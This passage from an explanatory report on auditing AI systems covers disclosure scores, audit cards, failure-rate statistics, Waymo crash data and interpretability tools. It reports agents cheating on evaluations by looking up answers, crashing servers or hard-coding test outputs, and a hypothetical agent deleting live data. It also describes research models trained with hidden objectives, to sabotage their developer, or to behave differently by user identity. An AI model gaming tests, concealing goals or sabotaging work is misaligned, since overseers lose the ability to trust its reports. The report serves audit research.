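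Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Most companies build their agents on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the model's card does not cover what the agent can do with its tools, memory and permissions. The PocketOS accident depended on such a combination. HubSpot, which offers tools for building business agents, states that an outside firm tested its product's security, but has published neither the methods nor the results. As with the White House study, an empty entry does not prove that nobody ran a test. The researchers invited every company to correct its entries, but only four gave substantive comments.

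### Why a high score does not show that a system is safe

A disclosure score measures how much of the information on a particular list a company has published, so a developer could gain points by publishing thorough evidence that its model is dangerous. Scores for frameworks have a similar limit, because Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

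Scores also depend on which list of criteria is used. OpenAI scored 83% on the White House commitments and 33% on its framework, and it belonged to a middle group that averaged 36 points in the transparency index. Companies can also raise their scores by putting more effort into disclosure. After seeing their preliminary scores in that index, they clarified or added information and gained almost ten points on average, although their models were no safer.

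Low scores are also ambiguous, since a company may do careful work and publish little of it. Readers can still use them to see where the company's word is the only assurance available.

### Audit cards

The same problem arises when an outside group tests a model and publishes its findings. "We found no dangerous behaviour" could come from specialists with a month and full access or from a contractor with an afternoon. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard form for the context that readers need. An audit card covers six subjects, and throughout it the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The imaginary audit of PocketOS in March 2026 might have produced this one:

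| Subject | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who did the audit | Two security engineers who had never audited an AI agent |
| What they examined | The agent as installed, with its files and tokens; the findings expire if the model or any permission changes |
| How they did it | Twenty tasks with a deliberate credential mismatch, in a copy of the environment |
| Access and resources | The agent's rules and transcripts, but not the model's weights; three days |
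| Integrity | PocketOS chose the auditors and paid a fixed fee |
| Review | No independent review; readers can send corrections to a published address |

With this card, a reader could see that the auditors had little relevant experience, and that twenty tasks might easily miss a rare failure.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers on advanced models, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that stated and justified having no review would get full marks for that subject.

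### Is disclosure enough?

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that people who call for transparency often confuse seeing a system with understanding it, and that neither gives them the power to govern it. This criticism applies to much of what developers publish. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the safety sections of model cards often contain warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests or observed failures. That warning is true of nearly every language model, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a particular one. Even a reader who understands a disclosure may be unable to act on it. Anyone could have noticed, for example, that Google DeepMind had dropped the number from its threshold, but that did not oblige the company to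 restore it.

The main argument for disclosure is that it lets other people find errors, including people the developer would not have thought to ask. OpenAI had stated which version of the virology test it used, so Reed and colleagues could offer an explanation for the identical scores of o3 and o1. xAI had promised in its published framework to share test results, so Stelling and colleagues could point out that it had released Grok 4 without a model card. Zhu could count unannounced changes only where old versions of a framework still existed. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so outsiders can read the document's list of changes but cannot check it.

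This reply is convincing when a disclosure is specific and someone has the skill and time to examine it. It is a stronger answer to the point about understanding than to the point about power, because a developer can ignore a correction unless a customer, court or regulator acts on it.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some things secret. Detailed test questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which can make the questions useless for testing them. A full description of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them. Some information belongs to governments or business partners.

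These reasons usually justify withholding particular details, not whole subjects. For example, the danger of publishing a question about weapons does not justify hiding how many questions the test had or how well human experts did on it. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question, with dangerous parts removed if necessary. Under STREAM, a developer can also meet a requirement without revealing sensitive details if a third party confirms them.

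## How much can be learned by testing a system from outside?

Testers with only black-box access don't need a theory of how a system works. They give it tasks, watch what it does and calculate a number, such as a failure rate, that anyone can compare with a requirement. That number's usefulness depends on how many situations the testers tried, how they chose them and how they scored the results.

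### From single runs to a failure rate

For a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, a black-box test would have six steps:

1. Define the behaviour, for example "the agent deleted live data without a person's approval".
2. Sample situations. The testers might draw tasks at random from the agent's past work, or pick tasks where they expect trouble.
3. Run the agent in each situation, in a harmless copy of the environment, with the same model, rules, tools and settings as in real use.
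4. Score each run. A program can check whether a storage volume still exists. Subtler behaviour needs a person or a second model to judge it.
5. Estimate the failure rate and its margin of error.
6. Generalise from these runs to future use.

The last step, generalising from the test to other tasks, is the least secure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes two things a single score could represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a wider margin of error because it also has to account for chance in which questions the testers drew. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company deciding whether to install an agent needs the generalised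 figure, since its own tasks won't be the ones in the test.

Generalising from test results also requires a sample that resembles real use. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their tasks at random, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get.

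A test's results can depend more on how its questions are worded than on which model is tested. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the model explained 10–18%. The institute also found that questions from real people were far more diverse than machine-generated ones, so testers who let a language model write all their questions could get a misleading result.

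Even a good sample leaves a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. If the observed failure rate is p over n independent pass-or-fail runs, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. An agent that fails 12 of 400 runs has an observed failure rate of 3%, with a standard error of 0.85 percentage points and an interval from about 1.3% to 4.7%. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

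### When every test passes

That formula doesn't work when no failures occur in testing, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Auditors testing for a rare and dangerous behaviour will often see no failures, so they need another calculation.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

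| Independent runs, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 29,960 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The imaginary auditors of PocketOS gave the agent 20 tasks with a credential mismatch. If it passed them all, they could rule out only failure rates above 14%. An agent that deleted live data in one out of 50 such situations would pass all 20 about two-thirds of the time.

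Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 29,960 runs without a failure, or about 47,400 runs if one fails. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for some uses, because an agent that met such situations 1,000 times a day would fail once every ten days on average.

### Tests that repeat one another

These figures hold only if the runs are independent, and often they are not. A tester can easily produce 3,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and having a language model reword each one 30 times. But an agent that handles a scenario safely in one wording will probably do so in most of the others, so the extra variants add little information.

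Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same scenario. A correlation of 0 means the variants are independent, and 1 means they always pass or fail together. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 tests provide as much information as about 3,000 / 15.5, or 194, independent ones. If they all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

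This correction is harder when no test fails, because testers can't estimate the correlation from the results and have to take it from earlier tests or assume a value. In the worst case, with a correlation of 1, the 3,000 tests count as only 100 and the upper bound is 3%.

Miller measured how questions that share a passage affect the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when the calculation accounted for shared passages. Since precision depends on the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases similarly, by resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings.

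Running the same scenario several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, warns that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Repetition does not, however, reduce the variation that comes from which scenarios the testers chose. In an example of Miller's, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds.

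### The driving-miles argument

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They treated each mile as one test and asked how many miles without a death would show that self-driving cars did no worse than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

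A record with no deaths is also the best case. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need roughly 400 years to drive. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

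By June 2026, Google's successor company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
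| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, while the human benchmark predicts about 58. The difference is convincing despite the small count, because the exact Poisson method, a standard way to handle rare events, gives a plausible range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number of crashes, all far below 58. Showing a very large difference takes many fewer miles than measuring a rate precisely.

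Deaths are still too rare to judge safety by them alone. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the usual standard of evidence. Waymo acknowledges it has too few miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

The comparison depends on some choices that an auditor would want to check. Waymo does the analysis itself, although it publishes the data others need to repeat it. It classes a crash as "unknown" for serious injury if it cannot get the police report in time, and a few such cases could matter when the count is only three. But the human figures for serious injuries and airbags include no correction for unreported crashes, which probably makes Waymo's advantage look smaller. The result also depends on whether crashes or vehicles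 are counted. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so the fair comparison is with the higher figure.

The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow. Analysts have also observed that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The miles are less independent than those of human drivers, because the cars share software. A flaw in an update could reach the whole fleet at once, and an average over many past versions would not reveal it.

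Waymo collected these miles with nobody at the wheel, so it first had to judge from other evidence that the cars were safe enough. Kalra and Paddock's argument therefore still holds for the decision to release a car.

### Does the test measure the intended property?

A precise failure rate is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and the "safety" of a language model can't be observed directly either.

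*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Tests of the same property should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other properties (discriminant validity). If a safety test ranked models in almost the same order as a general-knowledge test, for example, it might mostly be measuring knowledge.

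Many benchmarks differ from the situations they are supposed to represent. Fewer than 10% of those reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. They give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not predict how a model will do with awkward numbers. The reviewers agreed only moderately when classifying the same benchmarks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

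Leaked test items can raise a score without any change in ability. The items may leak into training data, but an agent may also find the answers during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found agents doing this in its own transcripts. Some searched the internet for solutions to security puzzles, and others looked up newer versions of a program that already contained the fix they were supposed to write.

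Agents also exploited weak scoring. In one test they were meant to use a particular security flaw, but some crashed the server instead, and the scoring program counted this as a success. Successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 4.8% of the logs, depending on the test and the type of cheating. These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases.

Such shortcuts can change the main result of an evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, an independent evaluator. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 when people read the transcripts and METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the tests.

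Other faults make a system look less capable than it is. A task may have a wrong answer key or a missing file, or the model may refuse to attempt it. A limited computing budget can also lower the score. In one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore recommends describing such a score as performance under that particular setup, not as the most the model can do.

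Secret questions prevent one of these problems. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good, and somebody still has to read the transcripts to catch an agent exploiting the scoring.

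### Unreliable automated scoring

When a simple program can't distinguish good results from bad ones, testers often have a second language model, called a judge, score the results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%.

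Adding test items doesn't solve this problem, because a lenient judge is as lenient on the ten-thousandth response as on the first. More items only narrow the margin of error around the same wrong number. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual calculation gave standard errors 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would roughly halve the error of the safety test, at nine times the cost. Differences between judges were even larger in *CyclicJudge* (2026), where they made up over 94% of the variance on one benchmark at the default settings.

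A panel of judges can agree and still be wrong, so testers need some human scores as well. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a small set of human scores to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. Testers use these scores to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of acceptable runs it flags. If the true failure rate is r, the share of all runs the judge flags will be FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r.

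Suppose that the limit on failures is 1% of runs, and that the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 2% of acceptable runs. It would flag 2% of a perfect agent's runs and 2.88% (0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01) of the runs of an agent exactly at the limit. The testers have to distinguish between these two rates, but they know the judge's 2% error rate only from the human scores. If people checked 200 acceptable runs, the estimate of that error rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point, which is more than the 0.88-point difference between the two agents.

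Under the rule that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent would pass only if the judge flagged less than about 1.3% of its runs. Even a perfect agent would normally fail, no matter how many more runs the judge scored. People would have to check about 670 acceptable runs to give the perfect agent an even chance of passing. An imperfect judge can save a lot of work when failures are common, but when they are rare, its mistakes easily outnumber the actual failures.

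### Long tasks with few repetitions

Testers can do thousands of runs when each is a short question, but fewer when each takes an agent hours or requires an expert's time. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, specialists who probe a model by hand usually try each scenario only once.

Testing an agent's short steps separately does not fully replace testing it on long runs. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 step out of 1,000, and the steps are independent, then 39% of 500-step tasks will contain at least one such mistake. But real steps are not independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or build on it and make things worse. Only long runs show which is more common.

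A few long runs are still useful because one failure proves that the system can fail, but they provide much weaker evidence that failures are rare. The AI Security Institute wrote in its early account that the science was too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

### Who seems to be asking

Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is one reason auditors ask for more than black-box access. Their behaviour can also depend on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of this effect by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues.

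The researchers gave models identical tasks under 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI (including 23 safety researchers), invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. The main experiment used Claude Code, a coding agent that can include the user's email address in the text the model receives. The researchers set this address and added a short note about the user's name and work.

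Each identity received about 100 items per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three. The researchers then compared each identity's average with that of the general public.

| Task | Average shift for well-known AI people |
|---|---|
| Choose an action in an ethical dilemma and predict whether it would really take it | Confidence 1.4 percentage points lower |
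| Estimate its chance of solving a hard question | 1.5 points lower |
| Grade a response from 1 to 10 | 0.11 lower |
| Answer a borderline harmful request | Similar refusal rate, but reasoning before the answer 10 points more often |

These average shifts are small, but some individuals produced much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the general public. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they appeared to come from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they appeared to come from the linguist Emily Bender. The suspicion results are less certain because random variation in one identity's average was about 2.8 points on that measure, compared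 with 0.45 on confidence. The researchers stress that none of this reflects on the people named.

Fame alone does not explain the pattern. When the dilemma task was repeated with the model's reasoning switched off, well-known AI people still lowered confidence, while celebrities from other fields barely did. Invented people with AI employers also lowered it, but by less.

The researchers also compared Askell's identity with those of ordinary Gmail users on 24 models from several companies. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 models, and significantly so in 16. But the person with the largest effect varies between models. In a full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th. Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have exposed the effect in the main experiment, since less than 1% of it mentioned who the user was.

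The study mostly measured what models said about themselves, not how well they did important work. The researchers also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot. Other pilot tasks showed none, including one where the model judged whether transcripts contained cheating. The effect may therefore be narrower than the table suggests. Auditors still have good reason to vary the names, employers and email addresses in their tests, because a team that always logs in with its own accounts may learn only how the system behaves towards auditors.

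### Sampling real use or building tests

Some auditors conclude that they should look at what a system does in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, replied that random samples of real interactions do not "let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

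Sampling real use gives auditors the true mixture of users, tasks and wordings. But it can begin only once the system is in use, and it exposes customers' data. It is also inefficient for rare failures. To show that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, auditors would have to check about 300,000 sampled tasks and find none. Constructed tests can put a system in a rare and dangerous situation hundreds of times, before release and without harm. But because the situations are deliberately difficult, the failure rate in these tests does not measure how often the system fails in real use.

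Auditors can combine logs of real use with constructed tests to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose a coding agent meets a credential mismatch, with a powerful token within reach, in 1 of every 2,000 logged tasks, and deletes live data in 2% of constructed tests of this situation. The expected rate of deletion in real use is 1/2,000 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000 tasks. A program can search the logs for the situation, and a few hundred constructed runs are enough for a rough estimate of the 2%. The combined estimate is reliable only if the constructed situation closely resembles the real one, and it covers only failures that somebody thought to test for.

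Records of past accidents are one source of realistic tests. Waymo recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are useful evidence about known dangers, but human crashes are a poor guide to mistakes that only software would make.

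Trials with real users can uncover some problems that testers did not anticipate. NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, and with field tests in realistic conditions, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. One aim is to find previously unknown effects. Field tests partly answer Steinhardt's objection, because users do things that testers did not plan and a limited trial puts fewer people at risk. Field tests cannot reveal problems that depend on a tool or ability the system does not yet have, so somebody still has to imagine those problems and build tests for them.

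## What does access to a model's internals and reasoning add?

Black-box tests reveal failures only in situations that somebody thought to try. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who want firmer conclusions must also examine the model's internals and how its developer built it. Since then, researchers have run experiments in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it. Access to training data helped the second group a good deal. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models, but made no difference or even hindered the search with others.

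### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. Such guesses have missed flaws such as backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Testers outside the system also can't examine its parts separately. If a filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, testers can't tell whether the model itself is safe. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

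With full access to the weights, auditors can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for failures more efficiently than by trial and error. They can study the model's internal activity, or train the model a little further to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. To reduce the risk of theft, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

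*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results are concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, the same methods work on any kind of model, and the developer takes fewer risks by allowing them. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access. Its position is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues. They show that deeper access allows more kinds of scrutiny, but they do not show how many more faults auditors would find.

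### Written reasoning and training data

The chain of thought is the easiest internal evidence to use because it is already in words. At PocketOS, the text the agent produced just before the deletion would be better evidence than its later "confession", because the agent was not yet responding to an accusation.

Training data can show where a behaviour came from. Auditors usually search it by meaning instead of exact wording, because they rarely know which words to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The researchers found training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in their original language. Questioning the model would not have revealed these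 examples.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every fragment. A linear probe is a simple formula used to predict one piece of information from an activation.

Suppose auditors want to know whether a coding agent represents internally that it is working on live data. They collect its activations from situations where they know whether the data is live. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method.

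| Situation | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Live data | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Live data | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Staging | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Staging | (2, 3) | 1 |

The average activation is (3.5, 1.5) for live data and (1.5, 2.5) for staging. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −1), the direction in which the two groups differ. The probe therefore scores an activation by doubling its first number and subtracting its second. The average score is 5.5 for live data and 0.5 for staging, so the auditors set the threshold halfway between them, at 3.

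They then take an activation of (3, 2) from just before a deletion. Its score is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the situation as live. This would cast doubt on an agent's later statement that it believed it was in staging.

It would not settle the matter, however, because the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanied live data in the examples, such as the word "production" in a file name. Even if the information was present, the agent may not have used it. To check this, auditors can subtract the direction (2, −1) from the activation, which gives (1, 3) and a score of −1, and let the agent continue from there. If the agent now deletes volumes more readily, the information had probably made it less likely to do so. Changing activations in this way is called steering.

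### Tools that need no labelled examples

A probe detects only the concepts that researchers chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this limitation. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and might call one "criticism of government". But the dictionary may lack the concept that matters, and the name is only the researchers' interpretation. Common quality scores can't reliably distinguish features that the model learned from artefacts of the method, so researchers need to compare the results with those from networks with random weights.

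In the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match, and the versions in the study recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This process does not ensure that the sentences are true. Given a text about a dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore trust themes that recur across neighbouring fragments more than single details. They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the model did next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet, the tool's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into an activation and steered the model with the difference.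 This worked about half the time, and when it did, the model usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

### Are individual neurons readable?

Researchers turned to these tools because a model's basic units, its neurons, seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even on their most generous measure.

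Several studies from 2026 are much more optimistic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers could describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata published estimates for the open model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, calls these figures preliminary and says they depend on what counts as "one thing" and how much weak activity is included.

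*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what triggers them. One neuron contributed "John" to answers about both a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the author of a Gospel, which explains why it responded to two seemingly unrelated topics. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

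An auditor still has to understand how large numbers of neurons work together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's prediction error rose by just 2.9% when only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons were kept in the selected parts of each layer. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed for each fragment of text grew with model size. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total.

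Neurons already have some practical use. In *Part 2* of their study, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone extra training. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they required no labels. Most of the developers' methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This supports Casper and colleagues' point about dormant abilities, since a model whose knowledge is well hidden could pass a black-box test.

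### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well auditors work only if they know what the auditors should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They wrote documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model to act on most of these biases while concealing why.

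Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its secret. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the secret, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Casper and colleagues would predict this result, but it is weak evidence by itself. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of the data.

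Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that can play it many times. An investigator agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early theory, so the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. A second agent, which writes tests for a given behaviour, distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs. A third held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

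Interpretability tools and data search were essential to the investigator's successes. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the documents about the invented study. It may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

The researchers' agents, equipped with a natural language autoencoder, could find the cause without seeing the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not help. When agents could search the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, simple searches worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Agents with data from every stage did worse than agents with only the first stage's data, because they assumed the fault came from later training and searched there.

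### Which tools help an automated auditor?

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then had either weaker or stronger training not to admit it.

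An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
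| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's written output, so Sheshadri and colleagues count them as black-box. But the tools require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives, and an outside auditor may have to ask the developer for that control.

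Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Among models with the weaker training against admission, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned from documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% if it had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations.

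How much each tool helped varied widely from case to case. In one version of a model with planted scepticism about laws regulating AI, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found the behaviour in 15 runs with a tool that dictated the start of the model's answers. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped there, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users tended to say they worked at Anthropic.

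The agents often failed to use good clues from the tools. For example, one model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of such problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agents never used it. The low scores may therefore reflect the limits of the agent, Haiku 4.5 (a small model from 2025), as much as those of the tools.

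### An audit of five possible saboteurs

Agents can also lose evidence they have already found. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and left two benign. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to study the results.

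The researcher classified all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. Petri's overall reports exposed one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. In one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic".

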